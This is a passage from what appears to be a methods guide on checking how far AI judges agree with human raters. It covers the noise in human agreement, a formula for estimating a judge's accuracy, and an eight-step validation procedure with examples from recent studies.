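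The 77% is also uncertain because it comes from 85 pairs, and most of the comparisons combine one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. It rises to 83% if we use only the 50 pairs where a single other researcher scored both proposals, and falls to about 70% if we leave out the four proposals that appear most often. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could improve its score by learning that person's tastes.

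Before any filtering or discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the 92 pairs are unusually clear. Nobody scored the proposals again after a few weeks, so the share of occasion noise is unknown, though the recorded discussions give some indication of it. Of 129 disagreements, 17% arose because someone had misread a proposal, which another reading might fix. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what matters, and these would probably persist. Fable 5 classified the disagreements, so this breakdown also depends on an AI judge.

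### How to validate an AI judge

An AI judge's agreement with people is best compared with people's agreement with one another. On the chatbot conversations, Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha of 0.43 between Qwen 3 and people, well below the conventional threshold of 0.8. But the alpha among people was only 0.48, so Qwen 3 agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

On questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, this comparison gives an estimate of the judge's accuracy. If people are right with probability q and the judge agrees with a typical person at rate A, and their errors are independent, the judge's accuracy is

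m = (A + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

Suppose that two people agree on 68% of items, so that q is 0.8:

| Judge's agreement with a typical person | Judge's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 62% | 70% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 74% | 90% |
| 80% | 100% |

If the judge and the people share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the formula gives the judge too much credit. The validation therefore needs some items with known answers as well:

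1. Draw about 300 items at random from the real workload. Add items with known answers, including some where a likely bias points to the wrong answer.
2. Have at least three people judge every item separately, and give each of them a random part of the items again about three weeks later. Keep every individual answer, because a majority vote hides how much people disagree.
3. Run the judge several times on each item, in both orders and with two or three wordings of the instructions. Report the effect of each change separately.
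4. Compare the judge with each person, and the people with one another. Publish the counts as well as the percentages. In *DelegationBench* (2026), two reviewers agreed on whether an AI agent's action was correct in 95.5% of 200 cases, but there was no action that both marked as incorrect, and kappa was 0.17.
5. Break the results down by type of item and by the groups that the study will compare. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) tested two judges against 320 human labels, and both had an overall kappa of 0.67. On the type of label where people agreed least, one fell to 0.52 and the other to 0.40.
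6. Have people check some items on which all the AI judges agree. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that used a model to classify research papers, people reviewed cases where a second model disagreed, and sided with the first in 29 of 34. That check can't find mistakes that both models make.
7. Repeat the study's main analysis with each person's labels in turn. In *DelegationBench*, an automatic rule produced a correlation of −0.76 between two measures of the tested models. Correcting the rule with one reviewer's labels reduced it to −0.21, and with the other's to −0.39.
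8. If the judge passes, record the exact model version, instructions and settings, and repeat a smaller check whenever any of them changes or the material does.

On questions of taste or policy, where there is no accuracy to estimate, an AI judge should reproduce how people split. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, a judge that picks the first every time is consistent but leaves out the minority's view.
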